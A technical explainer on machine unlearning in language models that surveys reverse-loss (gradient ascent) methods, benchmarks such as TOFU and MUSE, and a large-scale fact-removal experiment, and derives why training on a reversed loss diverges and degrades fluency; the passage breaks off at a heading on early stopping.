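# Removing large numbers of facts from language models: why training on a reversed loss damages fluency and reasoning

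## Removing facts from a trained language model: terms and measures

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. For large language models, that part is usually a body of text or a list of facts, such as a private person's address, the text of a novel, or instructions for making a weapon. The simplest technique is to train the model on the unwanted text with the loss reversed, which makes it less likely to produce that text. This can work quite well for a few dozen short passages, but with thousands of facts it often leaves a model that writes gibberish and fails unrelated tests.

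### One sentence as a prediction problem

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, use the sentence "James Gobbo resides in Toorak" as an example. (Gobbo was a governor of the Australian state of Victoria; Toorak is a suburb of Melbourne.) From the words "James Gobbo resides in" the model computes a long list of numbers, its final internal state, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

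p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Toorak", 4 for "Melbourne" and 2 for "London". The probabilities are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, here "Toorak", and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.35 in this case, and would be 4.6 if the model had given "Toorak" a probability of only 0.01. It is zero when the model is certain and right, and it has no upper limit. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower this loss over an enormous quantity of text. It treats "Toorak", which completes a fact, exactly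 as it treats the word "in" after "resides".

To handle facts in bulk, researchers write each one as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak). They turn the triplet into a sentence and cut off the object to make a prompt. In this literature, a model usually counts as knowing the fact if it completes the prompt with the object. After removal, Wang and colleagues want the model to give a random answer or none.

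### What counts as success

The forget set is the texts or facts that a model should lose, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. In practice, researchers use a small sample of the retain set, or other ordinary text, to check that the model's behaviour has stayed the same. They usually judge success by comparison with a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, formally defines the aim as finding the model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of the retrained model.

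A model that had never been trained on the sentence about Gobbo would still complete it with something sensible, perhaps "Melbourne" or "Australia", so gibberish fails this standard just as "Toorak" does. The retrained model is also the natural control for testing whether the harm comes from losing the facts or from the way researchers removed them, because it lacks the facts but never went through a removal. Any weakness that it shares with the unlearned model may come from the missing facts, while a weakness found only in the unlearned model comes from the removal procedure.

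Not all researchers aim to match the retrained model. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, wanted a model's answers to harmful prompts to differ as much as possible from its original answers, and they accepted nonsense as a result. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, keep the retrained model as an ideal but note that retraining a large model is normally infeasible. Their looser goal is for the model to no longer hold the content of the forget set while preserving everything else.

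### Why remove facts, and why not simply retrain

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased, for instance after they withdraw consent, and language models can leak such data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 lawsuit over the Korean chatbot Iruda, which had generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Copyright adds to the demand. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to comply with copyright law. Ren and colleagues infer a growing need for unlearning from such rules, though neither Article 17 nor Article 53 mentions it.

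Another target for removal is dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological agents or cyberattacks. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that the reason for removing knowledge determines how thoroughly it must be removed. For copyrighted text, it may be enough that the model stops reproducing the passage. Hazardous knowledge has to be erased from the model, because an attacker who has the weights can recover knowledge that the model still contains but no longer outputs. They found no method that reliably erases it.

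The clean way to remove facts from a model is to delete the documents that contain them and train again. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, put the pretraining of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, at more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one chip). Their method for removing the Harry Potter books took about one GPU-hour. Jang and colleagues estimated that unlearning took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. Retraining must also be repeated for every new request. A developer can instead train separate sub-models on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical at this scale, because they require a special training pipeline and a lot of storage.

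### The reverse loss

Training lowered the model's error on a text, so raising the error again might undo the training. The reverse loss is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, and training on it makes the text less likely. This technique is also called gradient ascent because it moves up the slope of the loss, while ordinary training moves down. In the toy example, lowering the logit of "Toorak" from 5 to 1 cuts its probability from 0.71 to 0.04. Most of the lost probability goes to "Melbourne", now at 0.84, which still reveals a good part of the fact.

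The idea came from earlier work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Jang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2022, calling their method "simply negating the original training objective". They tested it on GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion weights, using passages of 200 tokens. When they removed 32 passages at once, the larger models kept nearly all of their average score on nine general tests. Removing 128 at once lowered the average substantially at every model size, but removing them in four successive groups avoided almost all of the drop.

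Two papers that followed in October 2023 disagreed about gradient ascent. Yao and colleagues favoured it, partly because they argued that large models have enough capacity to tolerate it. Eldan and Russinovich reported that it gave poor results on the Harry Potter books and built a different method. The amount of text to be forgotten helps reconcile this failure with the two early successes, since Jang and colleagues' standard forget set had 6,400 tokens and the novels run to about a million words.

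Yao and colleagues also found that the loss on the forget set is a poor measure of forgetting. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they raised this loss above 60 within about 200 batches of training examples. A loss of 60 on a token corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, yet the model still gave harmful answers, presumably because the loss covers only the exact wording in the forget set. The harmful answers stopped after about 1,000 batches, but by then the model was answering ordinary questions with nonsense as well.

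### Measuring fluency

The most common measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on some ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Some papers report the logarithm of perplexity instead. For example, Wang and colleagues give 2.66 on educational web pages for the unmodified GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, which is a perplexity of about 14.

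A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. Wang and colleagues recorded values above ten billion for some models damaged by unlearning. These models assigned the right words far less probability than random guessing would. In milder cases, the increase in perplexity differs between small and large models. When Jang and colleagues removed 32 passages, perplexity on a general text collection rose from 18 to 578 in their smallest model, which has 125 million weights, and from 10 to 18 in their largest.

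Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not write, so it may not reveal faults in the text the model produces. To judge that text, researchers have people or a second language model grade samples, or they compare the model's replies with reference replies.

### The general tests

A model may stay fluent after unlearning but lose other abilities, so researchers run standard tests before and after. LAMBADA is the oldest of the tests they use repeatedly. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects narrative passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. No language model tested in the paper scored above 1 percent. The table gives the other tests, with the percentage scores that Wang and colleagues measured before any removal on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights.

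| Test | Task | Guessing | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | about 0 | 51 | 68 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible ending out of four | 25 | 51 | 66 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, usually four options | 25 | 51 | 62 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems, free answer | about 0 | 2 | 4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | 25 | – | – |

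A ruined model still scores about 25 percent on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy by guessing, so the average that Wang and colleagues report over LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy falls only to about 17 percent. GSM8K is a poor test for models this weak, because a model that solves 2 percent of the problems has hardly any skill to lose. An unchanged score is therefore little evidence that its mathematical ability survived.

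Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's writing. After Jang and colleagues removed 32 passages from a model with 1.3 billion weights, its average on nine general multiple-choice tests went from 49.8 to 49.7 percent. Its score on four dialogue tasks fell from 11.5 to 8.5, measured by overlap with a reference reply.

### TOFU

In ordinary unlearning experiments, nobody knows exactly what the model learned about a subject, or from which documents. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented subjects. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fixed birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance, because GPT-4 otherwise produced many writers who were born around 1975 and had "echoes" and "whispers" in their titles. They then trained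 a model briefly on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Because the extra training takes little compute, experimenters can also train a second copy on only the retained authors, which gives them the reference model that real cases lack.

Forget quality, one of TOFU's two scores, is based on what Maini and colleagues call the truth ratio. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. They compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned model and the reference model, and use a statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) to check whether the two sets of ratios differ. Forget quality is the resulting p-value. A value below 0.05 means the models can be told apart, while a high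 value means only that this test found no difference.

Model utility measures how well the model still handles facts it was not meant to forget. It uses questions about the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. Each group is scored on the probability of the right answer, the overlap of the model's answer with it, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low result lowers it sharply. For example, eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

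Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods. Three included a retain loss, an added training term that rewards unchanged behaviour on the retain set. With 40 questions to forget, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more questions, some did, but the resulting models were unusable. After two passes through the forget set, one of these models described an invented author's plans as a series "behind running running running".

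*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU is small, and the model learns its facts in a short final round of training, whereas facts from pretraining may have appeared in many documents and many wordings. To study removal on a large scale, Wang and colleagues assembled 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, more than 800 times the number of questions in TOFU's largest forget set.

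## An experiment in removing tens of thousands of facts

In May 2024, Wang and colleagues asked how to remove a very large set of facts from a model as cleanly as possible while disturbing its reasoning as little as possible. They defined reasoning as tasks that need no prior knowledge of a subject, such as arithmetic or answering questions about a supplied passage. They hypothesized that a model keeps facts and reasoning separate enough to remove the facts without removing the reasoning. They tested the usual unlearning methods on three collections of facts, along with their own method, which edits weights directly.

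### The facts and the models

The smallest collection, zsRE, is a question-answering dataset with 19,086 facts. CounterFactual, which researchers had already used to test model editing, has 20,877. Wang and colleagues built the third, Wiki-Latest, from a download of Wikipedia that yielded about 16 million triplets. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite a million of these as sentences and kept the 332,036 that were valid.

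That last number is larger than the number of facts the models had to forget. Wang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared in the first ten tokens the model wrote after the prompt. By this test, GPT-2 XL knew 26,896 of the Wiki-Latest facts, about 8 percent, and GPT-J-6B knew 40,182, about 12 percent. They then tried to remove the facts each model knew. On zsRE, GPT-2 XL knew only 1,212 facts and GPT-J-6B only 1,951.

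### Three ways of making the facts less likely

The simplest method trains the model on each whole sentence with the loss reversed. For "James Gobbo resides in Toorak", this lowers the probability of "resides" and "in" as well as "Toorak". SeUL, a method from early 2024, reverses the loss only on the answer. Eldan and Russinovich's method, devised for the Harry Potter books, trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted text, finds the tokens that have become more probable in the copy, and trains the original model away from them.

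The table gives each model's average score on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, in percent. The number in brackets is the percentage of the known facts that the model still answered correctly after the removal. Before any removal, the average was 51 for GPT-2 XL and 66 for GPT-J-6B.

| Model and method | zsRE | CounterFactual | Wiki-Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL: facts to remove | 1,212 | 3,680 | 26,896 |
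| Reverse loss, whole sentence | 24 (0) | 18 (0) | 17 (0) |
| Reverse loss, answer only (SeUL) | 49 (10) | 36 (0) | 16 (0) |
| Harry Potter method | 50 (52) | 48 (60) | 29 (47) |
| GPT-J-6B: facts to remove | 1,951 | 5,702 | 40,182 |
| Reverse loss, whole sentence | 17 (0) | 17 (0) | 17 (0) |
| Reverse loss, answer only (SeUL) | 65 (74) | 67 (54) | 17 (0) |
| Harry Potter method | 65 (69) | 65 (54) | 17 (0) |

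SeUL on GPT-2 XL shows the effect of scale most clearly. Removing 1,212 facts succeeded for nine in ten of them and lowered the model's score by two points. With 3,680 facts the score fell by 15 points, and with 26,896 almost nothing of the score was left. Fluency also fell. On 1,000 educational web pages, the logarithm of the model's perplexity rose from 2.66 to 2.69, 10.82 and 96.95 at the three sizes. A value of 10.82 means a perplexity of about 50,000, no better than random guessing, and 96.95 means about 10⁴². Given the start of a sentence about the language that Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes (the answer is Portuguese), the SeUL model continued with "synonymous synonymous synonymous".

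The averages of 16 and 17 percent are what a model would get by guessing. After SeUL had run on Wiki-Latest, GPT-2 XL scored 26 percent on HellaSwag, 23 percent on ARC-Easy and zero on LAMBADA. GPT-J-6B scored 26, 25 and zero on the same tests.

Reversing the loss on whole sentences severely damaged both models, even on zsRE. One pass over GPT-2 XL's 1,212 facts, at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of one millionth, raised its perplexity on LAMBADA above ten billion. Three passes of SeUL over the same facts at the same learning rate did not change its perplexity. The most likely reason is that SeUL leaves alone the ordinary words around the answer, which other sentences also need.

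GPT-J-6B seems sturdier on the two smaller collections, largely because SeUL and the Harry Potter method had barely begun to work there. The model could still answer questions about 54 to 74 percent of the facts they were supposed to remove (the numbers in brackets). On Wiki-Latest, the same two methods removed nearly all of the facts, along with nearly all of the model's other abilities. The Harry Potter method did worst on GPT-2 XL, which lost 22 points and kept nearly half of the facts.

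### What else changed with the number of facts

The experiment cannot establish that a model breaks down once it has lost enough facts, because the amount of training grew along with the forget set. SeUL made the same number of passes through every collection, so GPT-2 XL trained on about 22 times as many examples for Wiki-Latest as for zsRE. Long training in a harmful direction would produce the same falling scores, whatever the number of facts. The experiment also used only three collections, which differ in wording and subject matter.

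The paper is also inconsistent about how long the training lasted. According to the main text, Wang and colleagues limited the unlearning methods to one pass to protect the models' reasoning. The appendix lists three passes for SeUL and five for the whole-sentence reverse loss on GPT-J-6B. They trained that model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts small added matrices, and they judged that this takes longer. In both accounts, the number of passes stays the same from one collection to the next, so the trend still holds, but the amount of training needed to ruin a model is much less certain.

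Training a model on tens of thousands of sentences can evidently do great harm with the ordinary loss as well as the reversed one. Wang and colleagues also trained the models with the ordinary loss, teaching them to end the text where the answer should come. After five passes through Wiki-Latest, GPT-2 XL's average score had dropped from 51 to 33, and its perplexity on LAMBADA had risen from 11 to 251. A variant that trained only on the answer position destroyed both models, even though its training data included unrelated sentences. Losing the facts does not by itself explain the damage, since the weight-editing method removed most of the same facts from both models and left their scores near the starting level.

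Neither reverse-loss method included a retain loss. Wang and colleagues left it out on purpose because they wanted a method that works without data from the tasks a model must still perform. Their results therefore show what the reverse loss does without a retain loss, and developers who had any suitable text would be unlikely to use it that way. The models, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and GPT-J-6B from 2021, are also old. Wang and colleagues chose them because the editing software they built on worked properly on both and poorly on Llama-2-7B.

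### Larger forget sets on newer models

Later measurements show the same pattern for gradient ascent without a retain loss. With a retain loss, the damage is smaller, and in the most recent study it does not always increase with the size of the forget set.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) included a direct test of the effect of removal size in their *MUSE* benchmark. They trained Llama-2-7B on BBC articles from after August 2023 and then removed some of those articles, beginning with 0.8 million tokens. On questions about the articles it was meant to keep, the model scored 55 before unlearning, as did a retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced the score to zero. The researchers stopped unlearning after the first pass in which the score fell below the retrained model's, so the whole fall happened within a single pass. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a bounded replacement for the reversed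 loss, also reduced the score to zero when used alone.

Adding a retain loss to either method kept the score between 27 and 45. The highest-scoring versions did well partly because they forgot little, since they still answered questions about the removed articles better than the retrained model did. Lee and colleagues then enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and the scores fell as it grew. The methods without a retain loss could not score any lower, so this decline must come mainly from the versions with one.

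Models learned the BBC articles and TOFU's invented authors in a short round of added training, whereas Wang and colleagues removed facts learned in pretraining. *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark about famous people, also tests the removal of pretrained facts, and its questions cover only what Llama-3-8B could already answer. Averaged over 100 people, gradient ascent on one person at a time roughly halved the score on questions about that person, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.7 to 64.9. When 10 to 50 people were removed together, the model began to collapse at 30.

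Other work has found similar thresholds. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), also on Llama-3-8B, general ability stayed fairly stable as the forget set grew from 50 to 100 facts and declined more clearly beyond that. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning became steadily harder as the share of TOFU's authors to be forgotten rose from 1 to 5 to 10 percent. Part of that increase may come from how TOFU scores forget quality, since a statistical test on 400 questions detects a small difference from the reference model more easily than a test on 40.

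The clearest exception is *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways to stop models from reproducing songs and books word for word. It compared requests covering 50 works with requests covering 100, using three methods that each included a retain loss, and measured the average change in score on six general tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations (RMU) lowered the average score by 15.6 points for 50 works and 29.5 for 100. A method that retrains the model on adjusted logits (UNDIAL) lowered it by about one point at both sizes, and a simplified form of NPO lowered it by 10.4 points for 50 works and 1.5 for 100. On Qwen3-8B, the changes were in the same directions but smaller.

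Doubling the amount to forget is unlikely to have made the task easier, so the choice of works, or chance in training, probably moved the result by several points. Jha and colleagues also note that a larger forget set meant more training steps in their design, so the effects of size and training time are still mixed together in 2026, as they were in the 2024 experiment.

### Requests that arrive one after another

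Real deletion requests come in over months, so a model may lose thousands of facts in small batches. Jang and colleagues found that removal in successive groups did less damage than removal all at once, but work on newer models suggests the opposite.

Lee and colleagues divided their 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and removed them one after another. The model's score on retained articles fell significantly as the requests accumulated. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each request in a sequence with the same request carried out on its own, adjusting the two so that the model forgot about the same amount and differences in forgetting could not explain the result. The request in the sequence reduced general ability more, and the gap widened as the sequence went on.

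Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind so far in *FIT to Forget*. They trained models on 600 invented texts and then processed up to 300 deletion requests one after another. In the table below, the reference scores come from a copy of each model trained only on the texts to be kept, and the other rows give the scores after 300 requests. One of the two retain losses is ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalises any change in the model's output probabilities on that set.

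| Method | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-14B: MMLU | Qwen3-14B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66 | 59 | 80 | 85 |
| Gradient ascent | 24 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| With ordinary training on retain set | 62 | 47 | 72 | 69 |
| With penalty on changed probabilities | 24 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| NPO alone | 58 | 51 | 72 | 58 |

GSM8K was too hard for the older models to be informative, but here it shows the damage better than MMLU does. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B kept more than half of its MMLU score but solved no GSM8K problems. The retain loss made a large difference, but its form also mattered, since the penalty on changed probabilities did not protect Llama-3-8B. By Xu and colleagues' measure of ability on the retained texts, gradient ascent had ruined Llama-3-8B by the 60th request and the larger Qwen3-14B by the 180th.

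Three hundred short texts are a tiny forget set compared with Wiki-Latest, so the amount of knowledge removed is unlikely to have caused this collapse. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, attribute it to interference between requests. Each request changes weights that earlier requests have already changed, so it can restore what the model had forgotten or push further in a direction that has already done harm. In a layer with weights W, an input x produces the output Wx, and an update ΔW shifts that output by ΔWx. Belieni and colleagues store the main directions of the layer inputs that earlier forget sets produced. They then remove the part of each later update that acts on those directions, so that ΔWx stays close to zero for the old material. On TOFU and RWKU, this prevented the collapse that the standard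 losses caused over a sequence of requests, and the models forgot just as much. The facts to be removed were the same with and without the projection, which suggests that the updates caused much of the damage.

More retain data may achieve something similar. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reran the four-part test from MUSE using NPO with a retain loss on a larger body of pretraining text. Each method got the same number of training steps, and general ability held up well through all four requests. Four requests is a short sequence, though, and Belieni and colleagues maintain that a retain set alone cannot stop general ability from eroding as requests accumulate.

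Apart from MUSE (3.3 million tokens), these later tests involve a few hundred items at most, while some uses of unlearning would need far more. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) removes the facts behind WMDP, a set of test questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks. It estimates that making a model safe in those two fields would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and suitable training text is scarce because existing collections are mostly harmless material.

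## Why training on a reversed loss does not converge

In several of these experiments, the damage grew with the amount of training on the reversed loss, and nothing in the training stopped it. The reason lies in the derivative of the loss.

### The push on a single answer

For an answer token y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p(y). Putting the softmax formula in place of p(y) gives

L = log Σ exp(z(v)) − z(y)

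The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit z(v) is exp(z(v)) divided by the sum, which is p(v). The second term adds −1 if v is the answer and 0 otherwise. The full derivative is therefore p(v) for every wrong token and p(y) − 1 for the answer. Over the whole vocabulary, it is p − e, where p is the list of probabilities and e is the one-hot vector, a list with 1 in the answer's place and 0 everywhere else.

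Ordinary training steps against the derivative, so it raises the answer's logit with strength 1 − p(y) and lowers the others. Gradient ascent steps along the derivative, so it lowers the answer's logit with strength 1 − p(y) and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The downward push is therefore strongest when the model has already lost the fact. It is 0.1 when the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9, 0.9 at a probability of 0.1, and 0.999 at 0.001.

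In ordinary training, the same quantity slows learning as the model improves. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 receives an upward push of only 0.001. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) includes a proof that under ordinary gradient descent the squared gradients add up to a finite total, so the gradient shrinks towards zero.

In the Gobbo example, the three logits start at 5 for "Toorak", 4 for "Melbourne" and 2 for "London". Suppose gradient ascent acts directly on them with a step size of one.

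| Steps taken | Probability of "Toorak" | Push on its logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 7.0 |
| 20 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.000 | 35 |

After four steps the model has effectively lost the fact, but the updates have only just reached their full size. From the sixth step on, each step lowers the logit of "Toorak" by about one and raises that of "Melbourne" by about one, so the loss rises by about two per step indefinitely. "London" gains almost nothing, because the updates mostly raise whichever wrong token is already most likely. The model ends up certain of "Melbourne", an answer the training was not meant to teach.

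Training on a reversed loss does not converge because the loss has no lower limit and its push does not fade as the loss falls. The limit is missing because log p(y) falls towards minus infinity as p(y) approaches zero. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) already listed this among the main faults of gradient ascent. The push would vanish only if p(y) were exactly 1, and training moves p(y) away from 1. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that the objective therefore has no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights at which training would come to rest.

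### Why Adam does not cure the problem

A model computes the logit of "Toorak" by multiplying its final internal state h by the row of the output matrix that belongs to "Toorak". One step of gradient ascent subtracts η(1 − p)h from that row, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gives "Toorak". This lowers the logit by η(1 − p) times the squared length of h. Once the fact has gone, p is close to 0, so each step lowers the logit by nearly the same amount as long as h keeps its length. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple classifier of this kind to explain why gradient ascent diverges.

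Most unlearning experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient steps. These optimizers divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which keeps steps from becoming too large or too small. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) shows the effect by removing AdamW's running averages and weight decay (a slight pull of every weight towards zero). Every weight then moves by exactly the learning rate in each update, and the gradient determines only whether it moves up or down.

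Such a rule limits the speed of the divergence by keeping the steps about the same size even if the gradient grows a thousandfold. But it also removes the slow start, because the small gradient from a well-known fact now produces a full-sized step. It also doesn't make the steps cancel, as they largely do in ordinary training, where the gradient on a weight near its best value changes sign from one batch to the next. Lowering the probability further always reduces the reversed loss, so its steps tend to add up.

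Weight decay is too weak to stop the divergence. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.01, a common value. In the simplified picture, where every weight moves by the learning rate at each step, weight decay would cancel steady updates in one direction only once the weight had reached about 100 in size. Most weights in a language model are far below 1. Multiplying the whole loss by a small number does not help either, because Adam divides that number out. A lower learning rate slows the divergence, but it slows the forgetting equally.

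### The proof of linear divergence

How quickly does a model move away from its starting point? Zhang and colleagues answered this exactly for logistic regression, a model with a single score for each example. The score is the product of the example's features x and the weights θ, and a sigmoid function turns it into the probability that the label is 1 rather than 0. They ran plain gradient steps of size η on the reversed loss, averaged over n forget examples, with no retain set, and measured how far the scores of those examples had moved after t steps, taking the square root of the summed squares. This distance always lies between

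C₁ η t / √n and C₂ η t / √n

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on t. After twice as many steps, the model is roughly twice as far away, and this continues without end. For NPO, the bounded replacement, the same distance grows only with the logarithm of t.

The theorem assumes that the starting weights have a limited size, so the model cannot begin nearly certain about any example and the push is never negligible, even at the first step. It also assumes that there are no more forget examples than features, and that the examples' feature vectors have lengths within fixed limits and are nearly at right angles to one another. Pushing one score down therefore hardly affects the others. Each score falls by about η/n per step, and the √n in the formula comes from combining n such movements.

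These conditions are very different from those in a language model, where thousands of facts share the same weights and many of the same words. The theorem also covers only the distance from the starting point, not whether the model gets worse at anything else. Zhang and colleagues proved it for plain gradient steps, but their language-model experiments used AdamW.

The theorem does suggest how much further a larger forget set can move a model's weights. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 XL was trained on about 22 times as many examples from Wiki-Latest as from zsRE. If the facts did not interact, as in the theorem, the larger collection would move the weights about √22, or 4.7, times as far. If the updates for different facts all pointed the same way, the weights could move up to 22 times as far. The distance for a real language model presumably falls somewhere in between.

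Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the model's predictions on the forget set close to those of the retrained model. As training continued, the model's predictions on the retain set drifted further from the retrained model's. The same happened when they added a retain loss, even though they had chosen the learning rates to keep training stable for all 2,000 steps.

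### Growing weights in the MLP layers

*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) studies where the growth occurs in a plain feed-forward network with many layers and a softmax at the end. It assumes that the loss is heading to infinity and works backwards through the network.

Their argument uses the gap m, which is the highest wrong logit minus the answer's logit. With C possible tokens, the loss always lies between m and log(1 + C exp(m)). If the loss grows without limit, m must too, so either some wrong logit goes to plus infinity or the answer's logit goes to minus infinity. The Gobbo example follows this pattern, with both the loss and the gap at about 35 at step 20.

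The logits are the product of the final weight matrix and the output of the layer below. If that output is bounded, the logits can grow without limit only if the final weights do, so those weights go to infinity. If the output is unbounded, the gradient of the final weights grows without limit, at least at some steps, because its size is the size of p − e times the size of the output, and p − e never shrinks to zero under gradient ascent.

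Garg and colleagues then extend the result to earlier layers. The error signal passes back through the final weights before it reaches an earlier layer, so it grows as they do. This step assumes, among other things, that the layers in between never flatten the signal completely, meaning that their smallest amplification of it is positive at every step. The proof is somewhat looser than the theorem implies, because that amplification could still shrink towards zero as fast as the final weights grow, and then the conclusion would not follow.

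Most language models also differ from such a network because they rescale the final internal state to a roughly fixed size before multiplying it by the output matrix. With LoRA, researchers often leave both this rescaling and the output matrix unchanged. The logits then have an upper limit, although a model can become useless long before it reaches that limit. For language models, the evidence for runaway growth comes from experiments.

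Garg and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, to forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors, using small LoRA matrices and a retain loss. Over 1,000 training steps, the size of the gradient in the MLP layers rose to about 100,000. When they passed the product of the LoRA matrices through a sine function, which cannot exceed 1, the gradient stayed between 10 and 100. Weights and gradients grew far more in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. The comparison supports their claim that unbounded weights cause much of the instability, although it involves one small model and one forget set.

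The logits of unlearned models also match what we would expect from the derivative. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' ten highest logits for the first token of each answer after unlearning on hazardous biology. After gradient ascent, a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant words, had very large logits, while the original model's logits were smaller and more evenly spread. But models trained with NPO, whose push fades once a fact is gone, showed the same pattern as those trained with gradient ascent, so a push that never fades cannot be the only cause.

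### The course of a collapse

Zhang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent step by step on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B-chat and averaging over five runs. When the task was to forget 1 percent of TOFU's fictional authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. With batches of 32, that is fewer than five passes through the 40 questions. Adding a retain loss did not shift the peak. On the 5 and 10 percent tasks, forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to an extremely small value. On the 5 percent task, model utility quickly fell to zero and the model's answers turned to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues called this rapid fall catastrophic collapse.

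Forget quality only measures how closely the model resembles the retrained one, so its fall does not mean that the facts came back. A retrained model still finds some answers more plausible than others. Gradient ascent first brings the model close to the retrained one, but then makes the facts far less likely than they would be to a model that never learned them, and the resemblance is lost.

The timing also limits what the theorems can explain. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, so six steps are unlikely to have moved any weight by more than about 0.0001. When the model's forget quality began to fall, its weights were still far from the infinite weights in the proofs. The early collapse more likely comes from billions of tiny changes that all work in the same direction, and the proofs describe where that process would end if it continued.

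A more recent test showed an even quicker collapse. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a one-billion-weight version of Llama-3.2 that had already undergone another unlearning method. Within about ten steps, the average loss on the retain set reached the hundreds, whereas random guessing among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.5. The model's utility on TOFU was 0.000. They tested gradient ascent on only this model, as a warning example in a paper about how easily forgotten facts return. They took a step after every example, so their step counts are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

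### Why early stopping is unreliable

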